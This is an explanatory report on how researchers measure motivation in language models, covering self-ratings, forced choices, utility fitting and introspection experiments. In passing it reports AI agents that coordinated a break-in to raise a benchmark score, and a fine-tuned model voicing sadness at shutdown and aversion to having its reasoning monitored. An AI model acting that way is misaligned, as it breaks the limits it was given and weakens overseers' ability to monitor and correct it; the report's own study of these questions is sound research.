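# Outcome measures for motivation in AI models: choices, trade-offs, persistence and self-report

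## Motivation, interventions and what an outcome measure must show

An outcome measure is the quantity an experimenter records after changing something, to see whether the change had an effect. Researchers can change a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, through its prompt, its internal activations or further training. Some researchers want to know whether such a change alters the model's motivation, meaning what it favours, pursues or avoids. They have borrowed most of their measures from psychology, economics and the study of animal behaviour, and these measures do not always give consistent results.

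Suppose a team fine-tunes a model to favour debugging by training it further on a small set of examples. Afterwards, the model rates its liking for debugging at 90 out of 100. When offered a choice between a debugging task and another task, it picks debugging half the time. When given a bug to fix, it works no harder than before, writing answers of the same length and making the same number of attempts at a difficult bug. What has the training changed?

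A model trained to be more motivated to debug might afterwards say that it enjoys debugging, choose debugging in 50 of 100 paired choices, and put in the same effort as before. If the training examples included lines such as "I enjoy debugging", the model may have learned only to produce the line. The choices are hard to interpret without a baseline, since choosing at random would also give about 50. A rise from 20 to 50 would be a large change, but if the model already chose debugging in 50 pairs before training, then training did not change how often it chose debugging. The unchanged effort could mean that motivation stayed the same, or that the model was already putting as much effort as it could into every bug.

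### Motivation in the functional sense

In this report, motivation means whatever in a model makes it favour, pursue or avoid an outcome or a task. This definition is functional and does not imply that the model feels anything. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) take the same approach in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They adopt psychology's account of motivation as the process that starts, guides and maintains goal-directed behaviour, and test for it only through what models report and do.

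Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give a sharper version. A motivation for X, on their account, is a pattern of computation that favours the actions it represents as leading to X. Its influence is counterfactual: how far the probabilities of the model's actions would shift without it, and across how many contexts. They add that talk of motivations is a way of predicting outputs from inputs, and commits nobody to a motivation-shaped part inside the network. This suits experiments, because an intervention turns the counterfactual into something one can run. Let Y be a recorded behaviour, say the share of pairs in which the model picks debugging. Then

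effect = (mean of Y with the intervention) − (mean of Y without it)

and most of the difficulty lies in working out what besides motivation could have produced the difference.

A model that fixes more bugs after training may have become more capable rather than more motivated. Motivation shows in what a model does among the things it can do, so comparisons are cleaner when they use tasks the model handles well both before and after training.

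Compliance with instructions is harder to separate from motivation. A model told to choose debugging whenever it can will probably do so, but the experimenter has then measured its existing readiness to follow instructions. One check is to tell the model to avoid debugging and see whether it still shows any preference for it.

A model's choices may also reflect a trained policy, a fixed response that training has attached to a cue. A model that picks whichever option contains the word "bug" seems to prefer debugging until someone rewords the options. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, describe a similar case in nature. Some parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids, leave a patch of hosts with a probability that depends on how many hosts they have met there. This rule comes close to the best balance between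 staying and moving on, and the wasp need not weigh the two. Mallen and Shlegeris treat the difference between such rote patterns and goal-seeking as a matter of degree. That seems right for language models too, so it is better to ask how far a preference survives a change of wording, or of the route to the goal, than whether it is a real motivation. An origin in training does not settle how rote a preference is. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, also argue that training objectives fail to explain many of the task preferences they found.

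These possibilities often can't be distinguished by observing ordinary behaviour. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* points out that two systems can act identically on almost every usual input while pursuing different objectives. The essay recommends interventions because a well-chosen one can create a situation where rival explanations predict different results.

### Prompts, steering and training

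Prompt framing adds text to the input without changing the model. Nahum and colleagues put short prefixes before a task, one promising a $1,000 reward for completing it and another warning that effort would make no difference. Framing is easy to apply and reverse, but the model may give the answer that the wording hints at. This is called a demand effect, and control conditions help to expose it.

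Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it processes text. The experimenter finds a direction in them that correlates with some property and adds it to the activations while the model runs. For example, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) takes the direction from a probe that predicts which tasks a model prefers, then tests whether adding it changes the model's choices.

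Training changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model responds. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small Llama model towards a chosen degree of risk aversion. The target was 0.0045 on the study's scale, and the value fitted to the model's later choices was 0.00456. A trained change works without a reminder in the prompt, but a prompt can sometimes have a similar effect. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), stating a belief in the prompt also shifted choices towards it in all ten models.

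After any of these, an experimenter can look in six places:

- Self-reports: the model rates how motivated it is, or how much it likes a task.
- Forced choices: the model must pick one of the listed tasks or outcomes, with no way to abstain.
- Trade-offs: the experimenter attaches a cost or reward to an option and looks for the switch point, the level at which the model's choice changes.
- Persistence and effort: the experimenter records how long the model keeps at a task and how much work it puts in.
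- Refusals and ended conversations: the experimenter counts the requests a model declines and the exchanges it leaves when it has the means to leave.
- Activation readouts: a probe, usually a simple linear model, predicts from the network's activations what the model favours.

### What a good measure has to do

An outcome measure must first be reliable. If a fine-tuned model rates itself 88 and then 41 when asked the same question twice, a 20-point rise after training is not meaningful. Repeating the identical question is a weak test, however, because many models can run at a setting where the same prompt nearly always yields the same text. The score may then be perfectly repeatable but still depend on trivial details of the prompt, such as a comma. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) therefore also calls for parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between differently worded prompts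 with the same meaning. It cites a case in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that an earlier study had reported.

On a causal account that Lin takes from the psychometric literature, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the system and changes in it cause changes in the score. A rating of 90 for debugging is valid if whatever makes the model favour debugging also moves the rating, but not if the 90 comes from training data in which many programmers wrote fondly about hunting bugs. Lin stresses that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score. A model's ability to fill in a questionnaire that works on people does not make the questionnaire valid for the model.

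He also notes a complication peculiar to experiments on models, where the same output often serves as both the measurement and the result. In the debugging case, fine-tuning on "I enjoy debugging" acts directly on the sentence that the self-report will later record, so the self-report may change while the motivation it is meant to measure does not. One remedy is to measure something the training did not act on directly. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the term ecological validity for the match between a model's test score and its behaviour in realistic tasks.

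A measure can be reliable and valid but still useless for evaluating an intervention if it does not detect change. Health researchers call this ability responsiveness. Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010), in *The COSMIN study reached international consensus on taxonomy, terminology, and definitions*, surveyed experts on health questionnaires over four rounds, and 84% agreed that responsiveness differs from validity only in that it concerns a change score, whereas validity concerns a single score. An instrument needs responsiveness if it is used to evaluate a treatment, but not if it is only used to tell patients apart. In the debugging case, a model that already rated debugging at 98 before training can rise by only two points, so we could conclude little from a null result. Whether a measure appears responsive can also depend on the statistic used. Mokkink and colleagues mention a data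 set on which one common statistic, the effect size, was moderate at 0.39, while another, based on how well the scores separated patients who had changed from those who had not, was poor at 0.47, about what guessing would give.

Measures converge when their results agree. As Tagliabue and Dung (2025) observe in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, a single measure is easy to dismiss. If several independent measures correlate across many conditions, they are most plausibly measuring the same thing. This inference depends on the measures being independent. If a model rates debugging at 90 and then picks a debugging task in the same conversation, the rating may have primed the choice. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) finds that for some properties, such as flattery of the user, agreement between self-report and behaviour depends on this shared context, so the two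 should be measured in separate sessions. Self-report and behaviour can also conflict, as in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which reports several traits on which higher self-ratings generally went with lower behavioural scores.

The idea goes back to *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), which puts reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two very similar methods of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between two very different ones. One of the paper's examples is a 1937 study of drives in laboratory animals, which measured hunger with an activity wheel and with an obstruction box, where the animal has to get past a barrier to reach its goal. The two hunger scores correlated at .48, roughly seven tenths of the highest correlation attainable given the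 noise in the measures. That ceiling is usually calculated as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, here √(.58 × .83), or about .69.

In the same data, the activity wheel's measures of hunger and thirst correlated at .87, about as closely as each correlated with itself on a retest (.83 and .92). The wheel was measuring something about how animals behave in wheels, perhaps general restlessness, far more than hunger in particular. Campbell and Fiske concluded that a measure must also discriminate, meaning that it must not correlate with things it is not supposed to measure. If the debugging model's ratings of poetry, gardening advice and tax forms all rose as much as its rating of debugging, training made it more enthusiastic in general, or more agreeable, and the debugging result is not evidence of a change specific to debugging.

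### Where the measures come from

The distinction between stated and revealed preferences comes from economics. A stated preference is one that a person expresses when asked, and a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from the person's choices. The theory of revealed preference dates from Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it grew out of an attempt to rid economics of mental states altogether. In the theory's simplest form, X counts as at least as good as Y if the person picks X from a set containing both. Consistency conditions then test whether the person's choices fit together. One condition requires that if the person picks X when Y is available, they never pick Y from another set containing X unless they pick X there too.

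Economists are wary of assuming that people's choices are a more reliable measure of what they want than their words. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed the default in their pension plans. When new employees had to opt in, between 25% and 43% had enrolled six months after joining; when they had to opt out, between 86% and 96% had. The new default presumably didn't change how much they wanted a pension. Choices can also mislead in less obvious ways. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) discusses the practice of using the extra pay in dangerous jobs to infer how much people value a longer life. This can mislead because workers in those jobs are not typical, and people judge small changes in the risk of death badly. A model that tends to pick whichever option comes first poses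 a similar problem, because even a thousand of its choices can mostly reflect the order of the options.

Animals cannot say what they want, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. According to *Preference and Motivation Testing*, they have let animals choose between different types of bedding, flooring or temperature since the early 1970s. A choice does not show how much an animal wants what it chose, so researchers also made animals work for what they wanted. *Using preference, motivation and aversion tests to ask scientific questions* (Kirkden and Pajor, 2006) groups the methods into choice tests and operant tests, in which an animal performs a task, such as pressing a lever, to gain access to something or to escape it.

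Trade-off tests set one motivation against another. Brown and Birch review experiments in which hermit crabs received small electric shocks inside their shells. Stronger shocks made the crabs more likely to leave, but it took a higher voltage to drive them out if the shell was better or if they could smell a predator. In another experiment, thirsty rats crossed a tunnel to reach a sweetened drink, and they drank gradually more as the tunnel got warmer and as the drink got sweeter. A gradual response makes a trade-off informative because it suggests that the animal is weighing its motivations, rather than a single stimulus triggering the behavior.

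The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, crosses a harmful copper barrier more readily when the smell of food beyond it is stronger. Some researchers have taken this to show that an animal can make trade-offs without conscious experience. Brown and Birch think the finding is a reason to refine the use of trade-offs as a test for feeling, not to give it up. Measuring motivation doesn't require settling this dispute. Dawkins argues in *The science of animal suffering* that scientists can find out what animals want and do not want without solving the problem of consciousness. However, *What do animals want* notes that the strength of an animal's preference varies with time of day, age and season. The strength of a language model's preference may vary at least as much with what came earlier in the conversation.

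### The view that models have no motivations

Some people, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, hold that these methods measure nothing. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) writes that AI systems have no "innate preferences or underlying motivations" and are sequence completion engines that follow instructions and accomplish goals set by humans. He argues that preferences arise from living things' biological drive to survive and keep their bodies stable, which language models lack. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document that discusses whether Claude might have moral status. Suleyman also argues that when Claude later voices uncertainty about its moral status, it is repeating what its developers put in, so they learn nothing from it.

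The argument about evidence is strong and applies well beyond moral status, including to the debugging model's rating of 90. The broader denial is more open to dispute. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents (systems built around a language model that plan and act) have desires under many philosophical accounts of desire. It concedes that an account tied closely to human psychology might exclude them. So part of the disagreement is about what counts as a desire, which experiments on models won't settle.

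Whether or not AI models have minds, their behaviour has causes that experimenters can compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even philosophers who attribute preferences only to creatures with minds can accept that a machine's behaviour has the structure of choice. In his essay, Suleyman describes about 1,200 AI agents that, under instructions to maximise their score on a benchmark, coordinated a break-in to learn more about how to succeed at it. Anyone who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know how much of that behaviour came from the instruction, how much came from habits left by training, and whether the agents would have stopped if the break-in had lowered their score. These questions about motivation in the functional sense matter just as much if the agents have no inner life, as Suleyman believes. If a fine-tuned model picks debugging in 50 out of 100 pairs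 of tasks and a copy without the fine-tuning picks it in 20 of the same pairs, the fine-tuning caused the difference, and experimenters can then investigate what else it changed.

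## Asking the model how motivated it is

The simplest way to find out whether an intervention changed a model's motivation is to ask the model before and after. The experimenter shows it a task, asks how motivated it is on a scale from 0 to 100, and compares the ratings. Each rating takes one short answer, and the method works on models whose activations only their developers can read. But models also give ratings for tasks they can't do, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of the method. For example, language models in the study by Nahum and colleagues reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter.

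### Collecting the ratings

Nahum and colleagues collected ratings from five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) on 1,305 short tasks, such as explaining a piece of code, planning a holiday or counting to a billion. Before a task, the model was asked "How motivated are you to do the following ..." and had to give a brief explanation and a score. In a reworded version, it rated its interest, eagerness for the challenge, confidence, fear of doing badly and the value of the task before rating its overall motivation. After doing a task, it rated how motivated it had been and how motivated it was to do a similar one. It gave these later ratings in the same session as its answer, so it could see its own work. Everything else ran in separate sessions.

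Each model rated each task twice, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 on average. The two ratings of a task differed by about 5 points for four of the models and by about 16 for Llama. A 10-point change on a single task therefore means little for Llama, though averaging over hundreds of tasks makes much smaller changes detectable. Ratings agreed less when the wording or timing of the question changed. Ratings from the direct question correlated at 0.84 with those from the version with components, and ratings before a task correlated at between 0.64 and 0.71 with ratings after it.

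A model's rating of its overall motivation also reflects whether it thinks it can do the task. Among the component ratings, interest, challenge and value rose and fell together, as did confidence and lack of fear. Overall motivation correlated closely with both groups, including a correlation of 0.78 with the model's confidence that it could complete the task. The task set included 169 physical tasks that a language model cannot perform and 70 that it ought to refuse on legal or ethical grounds, and "capable", "physical" and "illegal" were among the most typical words in the explanations for the lowest ratings. So a low rating often means that the model can't or shouldn't do the task, rather than that it would prefer another. If a model's rating for debugging rises from 70 to 90 after training, it may only have become more confident that it can debug.

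### Ratings, performance and choices

To test whether the ratings were related to behaviour, Nahum and colleagues had each model do every task in a fresh session. GPT-4o then graded the answers from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including effort. Across tasks, the ratings correlated with overall performance at 0.33 to 0.41, depending on the version of the question, and with answer length at 0.18 to 0.30. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratings share 11% to 17% of their variation with performance and 3% to 9% with length. The upper figure in each range comes from ratings that the model gave with its answer in view.

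These correlations are about as large as those in research on people, but the impossible tasks probably account for some of them. A model that cannot water a plant will rate the task low and then give a poor answer, which produces a correlation even if motivation has no effect.

The choice test is better evidence. The model was shown two tasks and told to pick one and do it, but the experimenters stopped it once it had picked. When a model picked the same task in both of two attempts, its ratings of that task from separate sessions were about 12 points higher on average than its ratings of the other. When it picked a different task each time, its ratings of the two did not reliably differ.

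The ratings predict some models' choices much better than others'. On the fitted logistic curves, a ten-point lead in the ratings roughly triples the odds that GPT-4o picks a task (a coefficient of 0.111 per point; e^1.11 ≈ 3.0), but raises the odds for Llama by only about a fifth (0.020 per point; e^0.20 ≈ 1.2). On average, the models picked the higher-rated task in 58% of pairs, although tied ratings may pull that figure down.

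### Prefixes that raise the rating but not the effort

Nahum and colleagues directly tested how the rating responds to an intervention, which a correlation across tasks doesn't show. They put one of ten short prefixes before each task, eight meant to motivate and two to demotivate. The table gives averages over the five models, from highest rating to lowest.

| Prefix | Rating before task | Judged performance (1–7) | Judged effort (1–7) | Length in tokens |
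|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of money | 91.3 | 5.18 | 5.43 | 569 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 4.96 | 411 |
| Purpose | 85.1 | 5.34 | 5.54 | 549 |
| Competition | 84.2 | 5.39 | 5.58 | 534 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.34 | 5.58 | 521 |
| Money | 82.4 | 5.22 | 5.42 | 523 |
| Guilt | 82.3 | 5.33 | 5.54 | 524 |
| Legacy | 79.2 | 5.15 | 5.20 | 412 |
| No prefix | 75.2 | 5.41 | 5.56 | 541 |
| Futility | 68.1 | 5.16 | 5.38 | 465 |
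| Meaninglessness | 55.5 | 5.00 | 5.08 | 381 |

All eight motivating prefixes raised the average rating, but none raised average performance. Of the 40 combinations of a model and a motivating prefix, only one gave a statistically reliable gain in judged performance (Gemini with the competition prefix), and five gave a reliable gain in judged effort.

The punishment results are the hardest to interpret. Threatening punishment raised the average motivation rating by 12 points but lowered judged effort more than either demotivating prefix did. GPT-4o rated its motivation at 96 under the threat, yet when only one of two tasks carried the threat, it picked that task 43% of the time. A person might well do the same, because they can be highly motivated to do well at a task with a penalty attached and still prefer not to be given it. "Motivated" can mean wanting to do well at a task or wanting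 to take it on, and a single rating doesn't separate the two.

The two demotivating prefixes lowered ratings, effort and length together, but the wording of the futility prefix may explain some of this apparent agreement between the measures. It includes the words "there is no point in trying hard", so a model that writes 14% less after reading it may simply be following that suggestion. It also describes the task as probably too difficult for the model, which gives a model trained to be helpful a good reason to pick something else. The five models picked the "futile" task only 12.5% of the time. The money prefix, which promises $1,000 for success, does not suggest how hard to work. It raised the share of choices for the paid task from 50% to 81%, but answers became slightly shorter.

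The measures did not always move together, even under futility. GPT-4o's rating rose from 82 to 86 while its judged effort fell from 5.83 to 5.75. Mistral's rating hardly changed while its effort fell from 5.28 to 5.04.

The shifts in the ratings may also be demand effects. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people how motivating they thought 60 of the tasks would be. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected to motivate a typical human, and at 0.39 with what they expected to motivate an AI. Models that had only learned from text what people find motivating would produce the 0.47 correlation.

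Two further controls would help. One is a prefix that makes the work pointless without mentioning effort, such as a statement that nobody will read the answer. If answers still got shorter, obedience would be a weaker explanation. The other is an irrelevant prefix of similar length, because the comparison condition had no prefix and, in some models, almost any addition to the prompt can shift a self-report.

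### A questionnaire that responds to formatting

Tagliabue and Dung found shifts of this kind with the Ryff scale, a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure autonomy, personal growth, purpose in life and three other aspects of human wellbeing. The scale covers more than motivation, but it is a good test of how much self-reports change when the text around a question changes. The model rated 42 statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), each in a new session. Half of the items are reverse-scored, so a model that agreed with everything would not get a high score. Total scores range from 42 to 294.

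The experiment used three kinds of perturbation, none of which changed the statements:

- Format: the model had to put its reply in a code block, end each sentence with a mathematical symbol, or add a flower emoji after every word.
- Distraction: the model first judged whether a fictional conversation about self-doubt was suitable for a newspaper.
- An irrelevant preference: the system prompt told the model to dislike cats.

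The answers were steady within any one condition. Claude Opus 4's total had a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points over 20 repetitions, and its answers to related items were consistent. But asking for a code block raised its average from 178 to 204, or about 0.6 of a point per item, and the other four perturbations raised it too. Claude Sonnet 3.7's average of 210 rose to 253 after it judged the conversation, a full point per item, and fell to 194 with the mathematical symbols. Of the 19 comparisons with usable data, 16 showed a statistically significant shift.

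So the questionnaire gives consistent scores when it is repeated, but not when it is reworded. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the scores do not track one stable state, and they place more trust in their other experiment, which compared models' stated interests with the rooms they visited in a virtual environment. If an intervention study trained Opus 4 to have a greater sense of purpose and changed the output format between the two tests, it could find a 26-point improvement that came entirely from the format.

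The four models were also an unusual sample, because most of the commercial models that Tagliabue and Dung tried declined the task 80% to 100% of the time. The researchers attribute this to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional terms. The four they kept were three Claude models and Hermes 3, a version of Llama. Even one of the Claude models, Sonnet 3.7, refused too often to be scored when it had to add the flowers, though it answered the same statements in every other condition. Refusals can also distort a before-and-after comparison. If training makes a model willing to answer more items, its average may change only because the set of answered items has changed.

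### Checking reports against a known answer

Nobody knows how motivated GPT-4o really is to plan a holiday, so its self-rating can only be compared with other imperfect measures. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving models known preferences and then asking the models to report them.

They made up 100 decision-makers, each facing one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character always takes the option with the higher score:

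score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is the value of an attribute, rescaled so that all five are comparable. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on 50 choices per character, and the weights never appeared in the training text. They then gave the models new choices, worked out from these the weights each model was actually using, and in separate sessions asked it to report how heavily it weighted each attribute.

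The training worked. The weights behind the models' choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o Mini. The weights the models reported correlated with the ones they used at 0.54 and 0.50. The models could not have guessed these weights from common sense, because they were random. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. When copies of the models without the fine-tuning answered the same questions, their reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. A correlation of 0.54 leaves plenty of error, but the highest figure that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

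This is the strongest evidence that a model's self-report can carry information about what drives its choices. However, the evidence concerns the preferences of characters, such as Macbeth's taste in condos. A model that can describe those may not be able to describe its own preferences, such as preferring debugging to poetry.

The result also depends on the model and the length of training. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models, by training adapters (small sets of added weights). A third of the way through training, the largest model's choices already matched the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. By the end the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included a self-report. An experimenter who relied on self-report at the earlier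 point would have missed most of a large change in behaviour.

Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose just as well but never learned to report accurately. In the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions, the reports even correlated negatively with the choices, and Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain why. They also tested Gemma-4, another open model family. Some runs of its 31-billion-parameter version combined strong choices with accurate reports, but in every other run with strong choices, the correlation between reports and choices was 0.3 or lower.

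A model's report of a preference may be accurate without being caused by that preference. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that training can produce the preference and the report separately. Fine-tuning on examples of choosing debugging might make a model favour debugging and, by another route, teach it to say that it does. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, likewise note that the models in the Macbeth experiment may have been drawing on stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring themselves as they decided. If the experimenter then steers the model's activations, its choices might change while a stored self-description stays the same, because steering leaves the weights unchanged.

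Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared cause of choices and reports inside the network. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two patterns. In 32 models with accurate reports, the patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 (identical patterns would score 1). In 32 models that chose equally well but reported badly, the average was 0.08. This suggests accurate reports tend to draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. The two groups overlap, though, so a low similarity does not show that a particular model's reports are wrong.

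### Training a model to affirm or deny

None of these experiments taught the model what to say about itself before testing its reports. Developers often do, and this can remove a report's value as evidence. By Bayes' rule, a report changes the odds that a model has some motivation by the ratio

P(report, if the model has the motivation) ÷ P(report, if it does not)

Suppose a model would rate debugging above 80 with probability 0.6 if it favoured debugging and 0.2 if it did not. A high rating then triples the odds that it favours debugging. If fine-tuning on "I enjoy debugging" makes the model give a high rating with probability 0.98 in either case, the rating no longer changes those odds.

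The argument applies equally to denials. Tagliabue and Dung observe that if developers reward a model for saying it has no feelings, its saying so is not evidence that it has none, and that a model trained always to say it suffers would be no more informative. They add that a model can pick up such habits without anyone intending it, from training on text another model wrote. Training can also hide an ability to report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspection exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better.

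Training a model to make one claim about itself can change what else it says about itself. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it is conscious. According to the summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the model then also expressed sadness about being shut down, an aversion to having its reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy, none of which appeared in the training text. These additions may not mean that the training changed anything deeper than what the model says, because Chua and colleagues got much stronger shifts in generally the same directions by just instructing the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious. The fine-tuned model may have learned to play a conscious character and to express opinions that fit it.

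Researchers have also tried to find out whether trained denials are truthful. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), GPT, Claude and Gemini models almost always denied having experiences under control prompts but described them after a prompt that directed them to attend to their own processing. In Llama 70B, suppressing internal features related to deception and role-play made such descriptions more common, which could mean that the denials were false. By contrast, in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026), smaller open models denied being sentient, and classifiers that try to detect from a model's activations whether it is being truthful gave no sign that the denials were lies. Neither approach restores the evidence that training removed. The prompt about attending to their own processing may have produced the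 models' descriptions of experience, just as fine-tuning produced the denials.

Training on self-reports can make them more accurate. In a second round, Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o Mini. It also rose for new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o Mini.

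Here the trainers knew the right answer, which differed from case to case, so the models could do well only by reporting accurately. Nobody knows the correct answers to questions about a model's feelings, so a developer can only reward an answer chosen in advance. Reports of motivation in the functional sense are easier to check, because experimenters can measure choices. They could train a model to report how often it picks debugging, using its measured choices as the correct answers, and then test its reports on kinds of task left out of the training.

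## Forced choices between tasks and outcomes

The main advantage of a forced choice is that a model has to pick one task over another, whereas it can give every task a rating of 90. Forced choices also get answers from models trained to sound neutral, which is why *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, uses them. The drawback is that a model with no preference also has to choose, and its answer looks the same as one that reflects a strong preference.

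### From pairs to utilities

The best-known study of this kind is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. If a model picked the parrot 15 times, they recorded a probability of 0.75 that it would choose the parrot over the other outcome.

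Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965 of them. They first fitted provisional utilities to the answers for a random selection of pairs in which each outcome appeared twice. Then they kept adding pairs that looked close in utility and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. Close pairs are the most informative because a model's choice between very unequal outcomes, such as saving a child and receiving a coffee mug, can be predicted without collecting 20 answers.

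A utility is a number fitted to each option so that the differences between the numbers predict the choices. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, in which an option's utility varies from one comparison to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The option with the higher utility on that occasion wins, so

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose debugging has a mean of 1, writing a poem has a mean of 0, and both variances are 1. The fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should pick debugging in 76 of 100 choices. A gap of 2 gives about 0.92, and no gap gives 0.5. To fit the utilities, a computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the observed ones.

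The formula also predicts choices the model hasn't been asked to make. Suppose the model picks debugging over the poem 76% of the time and the poem over a tax form 76% of the time. With all variances at 1, the two utility gaps add up to 2, so the model should pick debugging over the tax form 92% of the time. If it usually picks the tax form instead, no set of utilities will fit all three results well. Researchers therefore leave some pairs out of the fitting and check how often the utilities predict the model's choices between them.

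Utilities have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every task's mean utility leaves every predicted choice the same, so if training made a model keener on all tasks equally, its choices between them would not reveal the change. *Social Priors* (2026) addresses this by letting the model opt out and fixing the utility of opting out at zero. The model then usually picks tasks with positive utility over opting out, and a general rise in keenness becomes visible.

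### Models that favour a position

Suppose a model picks the first option 90% of the time, whatever the options are. If debugging always comes first, the model picks it 90% of the time, and a fit with variances of 1 gives it a lead of about 1.8 over the poem. If the poem comes first in half of the questions, the model picks debugging in 10% of those and 90% of the rest. That averages to 50%, so the fit gives debugging no lead.

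A model that chose at random would also average 50%, but it would score about 50% in each order rather than 90% in one and 10% in the other. The model with the position habit may have no preference between the two tasks, or it may have one that the habit mostly hides.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model picks the same position in both orders, it is usually indifferent between the options. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both when it was $1,000, so position seems to have served as a tie-breaker. Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices in many of the models they tested. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* likewise reports that position bias was concentrated in choices between options of similar utility.

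This explanation doesn't fit every model. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, while Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker bias and GPT-4o had little or none. After the order of options is balanced, a model like the smaller Llama appears indifferent between all the options, but the results contain no information about its preferences. A good check is to make one option far better than the other, as with the $10,000, and see whether the model ever picks it when it is listed second.

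Balancing the order also understates the strength of a preference. A model might take the first option regardless of content 80% of the time, and otherwise pick debugging over the poem 90% of the time. It would then pick debugging 98% of the time when debugging comes first and 18% when it comes second, for an average of 58%. If training halved the position habit but left the preference unchanged, the average would rise to 74%, and an experimenter who saw only the averages would conclude that the model had come to prefer debugging more strongly. Reporting the results for each order separately would expose the mistake.

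### Do the choices fit together?

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 18 open models and 5 commercial ones. For GPT-4o, the utilities correctly predicted which outcome the model would favour in 92.0% of the pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to random answers. GPT-4o was also decisive, giving its more frequent answer 90.3% of the time on average. Random answers would score 58.7%, because 20 random answers to the same pair rarely split evenly.

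Predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put a long software log before the question. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

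The fit is similar for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, in four areas, including animals and public policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%.

Forced choices can also detect the effect of training. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. On questions left out of the training, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the training and the test used the same kind of question, so the result has the same weakness as fine-tuning a model on "I enjoy debugging" and then asking whether it enjoys debugging.

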